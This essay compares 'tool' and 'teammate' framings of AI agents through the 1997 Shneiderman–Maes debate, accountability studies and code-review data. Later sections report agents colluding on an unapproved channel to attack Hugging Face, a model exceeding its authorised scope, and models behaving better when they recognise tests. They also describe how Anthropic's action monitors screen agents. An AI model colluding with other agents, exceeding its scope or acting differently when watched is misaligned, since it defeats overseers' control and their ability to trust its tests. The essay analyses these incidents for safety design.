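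The hearing is weak evidence about whether labels change who answers for failures. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so no customer or operator could have shared the blame. Kwon's apology also did not settle legal liability, and the government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law.

### Leaders who answer for a member

Teammate advocates can reply that people on teams often answer for one another, as a sergeant does for a private's mistakes. A company could likewise make a named person answer for its AI teammate. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* treats each role's duties as part of organisational design, so a company could write this duty into the operator's job.

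But subordinates in a human team are also responsible for their mistakes. If a clerk pays a false invoice, her manager has to explain it to the directors, but the clerk may also lose her bonus or her job. Knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no bonus or job to lose. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that his company wouldn't penalise its AI for a mistake, but also that the mistake was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles and colleagues call it an "accountability wedge" when people assign responsibility to a system that can't bear the consequences.

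Like an AI agent, a search dog can't lose its job in any sense that matters to it, but its handler answers for it. A company can also retrain an agent, restrict its access or switch it off, much as a handler can retrain or retire a dog. These steps may prevent another failure, but they don't compensate anyone for the last one. The defense of calling AI a teammate therefore works if the team's leader keeps full responsibility for the machine's failures.

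In the ALEX-3 experiment, managers at companies with AI agents on an organization chart took different amounts of responsibility for the same kind of work. Compared with a tool's drafts, they took about 6 points more responsibility for a human employee's and about 9 points less for an AI employee's. They seem to have accepted that managers answer for their staff, but not applied this to AI employees. Calling the system a tool did not completely solve the problem, since managers still assigned it 14 out of 100 points of responsibility on average.

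Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies pair each agent with a person who is explicitly accountable for it and set minimum standards for review. Companies could do this whether they call the agent a tool or a teammate. Naming a supervisor may not be enough, because the managers already knew that ALEX-3 reported to them. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* adds that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes a company that named its agent Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made it. A rule that a particular manager answers for Kevin would have to get people to also ask who had approved the work.

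## What each position predicts about capable AI agents

A manager can answer for an agent's work only if she can find out what it did, and the agents of 2025 and 2026 often do more work than their supervisors have time to review. Shneiderman, Klein, Endsley and Cooke formed their views when machines were slower and did narrower jobs, but their writing still implies where an agent like the one repairing the invoices is likely to go wrong and what people should do about it.

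### What each view should expect

The user of a supertool can preview a plan and spot a bad one before it does any harm, and she decides that each action should happen because she starts it herself. An agent may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction, and she neither previews nor starts most of them. The tool view therefore predicts that harm will occur where people have stopped previewing and starting actions. Two findings would count against this prediction: that harm didn't increase when people stopped, or that the actions they had approved went wrong as often as the others.

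Endsley argued that machines need to coordinate with people more as they become more capable. The teammate view therefore predicts that better models will at some point stop helping much by themselves, because most delays and failures will come from coordination problems: handovers, checking and misunderstandings about the goal. This prediction would be refuted if a company got the full benefit of a better model without changing how its staff worked with it.

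The wording-only view predicts that when a new kind of machine appears, both camps will prescribe the same safeguards for it. It makes no prediction about harm or delay. The view would be refuted if one camp demanded a safeguard that the other opposed. It would only be weakened if one camp's principles led to a safeguard that the other was unlikely to think of.

The tool and teammate predictions are compatible, because one is about where harm occurs and the other is about what limits the work. Both are easy to fit to events afterwards, and anyone who derives them in 2026 already knows much of what has happened. A debate from 1997 is a stricter test in that respect, because both speakers published their forecasts long before anyone could check them.

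### Shneiderman against Maes

Early in 1997, Shneiderman twice debated Pattie Maes, founder of the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), they disagreed about whether people should keep operating software themselves or hand some of the work to programs that act for them.

Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", a term he coined in 1982 for software in which people point at what they want, see the result within a tenth of a second and can undo it. His FilmFinder program plotted 1,500 films as coloured dots, by year and popularity, and users moved sliders to filter them until the titles appeared. He also showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland with unexpected lines on it, each representing a group of people arrested for drug possession in one county on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent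 to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a chart.

Maes wanted software that had information about its user's interests, acted without being asked, and kept running while the user did something else. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let people create agents to buy and sell second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and hold out until a two-month period was nearly over. The agent would then negotiate with other people or their agents. Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, however good their software is, just as she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for doing so.

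| Forecast | Made by | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| People will search by eye, with thousands of items on the screen | Shneiderman | Partly right. Online maps and shopping filters work this way, but people also rely heavily on typed searches and recommendations |
| Speech will be useful only in niches, such as when the hands are busy | Shneiderman; Maes largely agreed | Partly right. Speech recognition is now good enough for general use, though driving is still an obvious use for it |
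| The social, human-like interface is not the future of computing | Shneiderman | Wrong about chat programs, which millions of people use |
| Matching people by shared tastes will matter in many fields | Shneiderman | Right. Shops and film services recommend things this way |
| The web browser will be almost the only interface within a year | Maes | Wrong about the date, though much everyday work did move to the browser |
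| Overloaded people will have to delegate to software | Maes | Right, but slowly. Agents that do long jobs took more than 25 years |

According to a press release from CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, Shneiderman's side believed that improved versions of existing techniques would serve well into the future. That prediction has held, since people still point, drag and scroll. The release also says that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Programmers who now delegate whole jobs to agents evidently want other things as well.

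Maes was right that people would delegate to agents, but she misjudged who would do it most readily. She said Shneiderman worked on software for professionals with well-organised information, while her own was for untrained people facing the disorder of the web. Programmers, who are trained professionals and keep an orderly record of every change, have since become some of the heaviest users of agents.

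She also limited her case to mistakes with minor consequences. She said it matters little if an agent suggests the wrong web page, and she chose such uses because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. An agent that edits a shop's tax code is well outside that limit. Her reason for the limit suggests that problems would start when people delegated work in which errors had serious consequences, which is close to what the tool view predicts.

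Shneiderman asked the promoters of agents to show what was happening so that users could monitor and supervise it. He was disturbed that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic. This complaint was his most far-sighted remark, because supervision is now one of the main practical problems with agents.

### What the 1997 debate says about the words

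Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing suggested. Maes told the audience that agents were a complement to direct manipulation, not an alternative, and imagined a version of FilmFinder with an agent that highlighted films the user might like. Her closing slide called for users to understand their agents and stay in control of them, and Shneiderman said he might have written it himself. He conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user, as long as it adapted out of sight, the way a car engine adjusts itself, and the controls stayed predictable.

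Soon afterwards, Eric Horvitz responded to the debate by proposing an "elegant coupling" of automated services with direct manipulation, and illustrated it with a program for arranging meetings. Slides for a University of Washington course taught by Ranjay Krishna list the question of whether the two viewpoints really conflicted as a weakness of the debate.

This is good evidence for the wording-only view, but Shneiderman still objected to the words in 1997, even though his opponent agreed with him about control. He said that terms such as "agent", "smart" and "intelligent" mislead designers, who then leave out important things. When someone asked how much autonomous behaviour direct manipulation allowed, he replied that he was "sort of not answering", because he didn't want to use the questioner's language. More than twenty years later, he made much the same argument about "teammate", and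 agreement about control again did not satisfy him.

Maes had suggested that the autofocus in Shneiderman's camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing the debate with that camera, and nearly every picture came out blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre. Shneiderman concluded that agents don't always do what people expect. He held himself responsible for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. A phone camera that focuses automatically is now one of his standard examples of a good tool.

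### Thirty thousand agents at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's own figures on how it supervises them. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked at least 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

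No staff could preview a billion decisions, so the supertool cycle can't work here in its original form. Like a preview, the monitor comes between the proposal and the action, and Shneiderman accepts machines that block an action under limits people have set. But his interlocks apply a simple rule, such as no reverse thrust in the air, while a monitor that screens research and engineering must handle actions that nobody listed in advance. The low rate of blocking doesn't show how well it does this, since a monitor that missed most of the bad actions would also block very few.

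For the teammate view, the interesting part is the selection of the 50 cases that people read. Klein and colleagues listed managing attention among their ten challenges, and choosing 50 cases out of 100,000 is an extreme version of it. If the cases are chosen poorly, even excellent supervisors could miss the one that mattered.

Researchers had thought about one person supervising many machines well before this. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University described a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once. In its simplest form:

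**fan-out = time a robot works usefully by itself ÷ time a person must spend on it**

Suppose a coding agent works for two hours and its supervisor then needs 20 minutes to check the result. She can run about six such agents at once. If a better agent works for eight hours but produces four times as much code to check, she spends 80 minutes on each and can still run only six. A more capable agent raises the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, only if checking time grows more slowly than working time. The teammate view predicts this, but the formula doesn't depend on calling the agent a teammate.

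Researchers on robot swarms went further and had operators steer the whole group at once, because nobody could attend to each robot. IMPACT did something similar with its plays. So researchers did anticipate one supervisor for many machines. But robots in a swarm usually do one job together, and their operator can often see from the swarm's overall shape that something is wrong, which isn't possible with thousands of agents working on different research tasks.

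### When there is too much to read

The best measurements of what happens to previewing come from human review of code. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per person had nearly doubled by the tenth month, when the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

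The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies those percentages to every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that they cover the same period as the growth.

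| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. But the number of reviews with a comment also rose, by about two-thirds, which was slightly more than the rise in the number of reviewers, so people were reviewing carefully about as often as before. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

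In 1997 Shneiderman expected operators to switch off an automatic system if they didn't know what it would do in an emergency. Many of these reviewers, who weren't facing an emergency, approved the change instead. Automated reviewers also took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

The tool view predicts harm in these conditions, but the company's records show little sign of it. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is evidence against the prediction, but only for harm that appears quickly. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mostly for safer changes.

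The teammate view explains the delay better than it explains the output. When people reviewed AI-written changes, the time from the first review to the merge was about 20% longer than for comparable changes by the same developers. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too. But the company in the study nearly doubled its output. It avoided the bottleneck by taking people out of part of the work, not by improving how they worked with the agents. Coordination limits output only when a company requires people and agents to do the work together.

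It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from ability. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use, which could mean that developers were learning to work with it. But people also get better at using tools with practice, as they do with a piano, so this doesn't favour "teammate" over "tool". Two models that reviewers had seen as large advances also came out during the study, and He and colleagues couldn't separate their effect from that of growing experience. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. Older code may depend on things that only long-serving staff know, so the smaller gain could reflect a lack of common ground. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

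This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so others may gain less. But open-source projects show the same decline in scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors who did not own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while human work showed the reverse pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which people who got involved with AI-written pull requests often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra work may depend on the project.

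The teammate camp had warned about part of this. The National Academies committee wrote that 30 years of research had shown that people monitor complex automation badly, with high workloads and a poor understanding of what the system is doing. It expected these problems to continue even with more capable AI, and it recommended better teamwork between people and machines. But the committee was thinking mainly of people who watch a system and miss a problem, whereas about a third of the pull requests at this company had no human reviewer.

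### Agents that formed their own teams

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. Three outside investigators, two of them from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, and said it had been running them with reduced safeguards.

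The attack fits the tool view's prediction better than anything in the review data. People started the tests, but nobody started or previewed the agents' communication or the attack. But the attack happened in an unusual setting, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary work. It also doesn't show that previewing would have been practical, because with so many agents running at once, OpenAI would have needed some form of automatic screening.

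The agents also meet much of Cooke's definition of a team, although the team included no people. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they pursued goals they could not have achieved individually. Coordination increased what they could do, as a teammate advocate would expect. But it also made them more dangerous, whereas Endsley and Cooke hoped it would make machines more useful to people.

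That creates a problem for the teammate camp's advice, because engineers who build an agent that can model a person's intentions, negotiate goals and maintain common ground will probably also make it better at working with other agents. The published accounts don't show that OpenAI's agents learned to cooperate from training in teamwork, and a general ability to use language may have been enough. Still, a tool advocate would have less reason to build teamwork skills into an agent.

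Neither Klein and colleagues' ten challenges nor Shneiderman's principles include the possibility that agents would cooperate too well, against the wishes of the people running them. Klein and colleagues worried about agents that fail to cooperate. Maes's group built agents that dealt with other people's agents, but with their owners' approval and for a purpose their owners had chosen. Swarm researchers know that simple robots can produce group behaviour that nobody programmed into any one of them, though those robots communicate because engineers built them to.

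The scale surprised people who study AI risk for a living. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that before she joined the investigation, she assumed a few agents had got out separately or one agent had created several helpers. She didn't expect separate agents to form large teams, so it is hard to fault researchers writing about drones and aircraft in 2004 for not expecting it either.

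### The safeguards, compared

The attack is a test of the wording-only view, because OpenAI and others have since said what they want to change. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI will restrict internet access, isolate its test environments more strictly and invest more in monitoring its models' written reasoning. The company will also escalate alerts faster and pause some activity if staff can't quickly explain an alert. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

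Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, quoted by TechCentral.ie, said that researchers had in effect triggered the incident by giving the models about 200 impossible tasks, and that the agents had not failed gracefully. If he is right, another safeguard would be to give agents an accepted way to report that they can't do a job.

The table sets these measures beside what each camp had already published. Neither camp was writing about this incident, so the matches are inferences.

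| Safeguard | Tool camp's texts | Teammate camp's texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what agents can reach | Interlocks | Policies that people can change during operation | Same |
| Monitor what agents are doing and planning | Continuous display | Make status and intentions obvious | Same |
| Pause activity when an alert is unexplained | Human override | Accept direction; control in time | Same |
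| Log incidents for later investigation | Audit trails | None in the ten challenges | Clearer on the tool side |
| Let agents report that a task is impossible | Completion reports, at most | Signal difficulty, as a team player would | Clearer on the teammate side |
| Stop separate agents from combining | None listed | None listed | Missing on both sides |

Neither camp would oppose any safeguard in the table, so the basic prediction of the wording-only view holds. The two uneven rows count slightly against that view, because an engineer who had read only Shneiderman would think of the log first, while one who had read only Klein and colleagues would think of the signal. A company that consulted both literatures would be safer than one that treated them as interchangeable.

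The empty row matters more in practice. Both camps asked how a person should interact with one or more machines, but they said much less about how the machines should interact with each other. Developers have begun to deal with this. Anthropic designed its monitoring to look for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as for immediate threats, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Tool advocates and teammate advocates could both support these measures without revising what they had written.

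### A model that did not stay within its scope

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The invoice agent would also exceed its scope if it changed the tax code after the developer told it to keep to the invoicing code.

Both camps have reason to approve of the decision. Shneiderman wants devices that are predictable enough for users to take responsibility for them, and users can't easily take responsibility for an agent that sometimes ignores its limits. Klein and colleagues require a team player to accept direction, and they foresaw the need for limits that people can change while an agent is running. Their proposal assumes that the limits hold. An agent that can get round its limits also needs to be willing to respect them, which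 is closer to what Klein and colleagues meant by a Basic Compact.

In this case, human authority also lay with a company, which made its decision before any customer had used the model. In most of the older examples, the person with the final say is a pilot, driver or operator who is present while the machine works. A developer at the online shop can reject a repair, but she cannot practically find out how often a model exceeds its scope across thousands of jobs. The company that makes the model can test for that, provided the tests show how the model really behaves.

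### When a model recognises a test

In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes reasoned that they were being evaluated, and that this made them less likely to secretly do things they weren't supposed to do. A model could therefore behave better in tests than at work.

This weakens predictability in a way that neither camp's definition covers. People usually predict what a machine will do from what it has done before. If the drone planner flew home at 20% battery in a hundred tests, the operator expects it to do so on the next flight. That inference fails if the planner flew home because it was in a test. Klein and colleagues warned that an agent that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, but they were worried about an agent trying to help. Shneiderman said in 1997 that designers should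 test interfaces thoroughly so that users could trust them, which assumes that software behaves the same way in tests as in use.

The tool view's partial answer is a preview, which shows the developer the particular action the agent is about to take, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's record. If the invoice agent displays every line of the tax code it wants to change, she can judge those lines without knowing how the agent behaves elsewhere. This works only if the preview is complete and she has time to read it, and the review figures suggest that she often won't have time.

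Capable agents pose a more awkward problem for the teammate view, because its proponents want a machine that models people's intentions. A planning system that can detect when its operator is worried about the weather works better, but the same ability could help it detect when an operator is only checking up on it. A designer who followed Shneiderman's list would have less reason to develop that ability, although a language model may acquire it from ordinary training.

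A tester could reduce the problem by making tests resemble real work or by examining records of real work instead. Either camp could accept both remedies. But the more an agent can understand about people, the harder it is to build a test it can't recognise, and the two camps have different reasons for wanting an agent to understand people.

### Collaborator, assistant, leader

Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls it an "AI collaborator" in its constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The company says there that the term isn't ideal, because it can imply more shared ownership than Claude generally has. This reservation is close to Evans, Robbins and Bryson's objection to the word "collaboration".

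OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, mostly calls the model "the assistant", though it notes that people sometimes say "agent" for more autonomous uses. An assistant works for someone, so the word implies rank more clearly than "collaborator" does, but it implies less about whether the assistant should raise objections or propose another goal.

Both documents leave people in charge, and their different wording doesn't show which company gives its models more freedom. To find out, a reader has to look at the rules on what the model may do without asking, when it should stop and whose instructions come first. A company could call its model a "collaborator" and still require it to ask permission for everything, or call it an "assistant" and let it run for a week unsupervised.

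Anthropic uses a third set of words to measure how much of its research Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

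Xu and Gao insist that the human leads in a team of people and machines, by which they mean that a person has the final authority. Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads a quarter of the company's research, don't necessarily conflict with this principle, because Anthropic means that Claude does most of the work between the instruction and the result. A researcher who supervises an AL4 task could satisfy Xu and Gao as long as she can stop the work, change it and understand it well enough to know when she should. The scale doesn't record how much of the work she reads.
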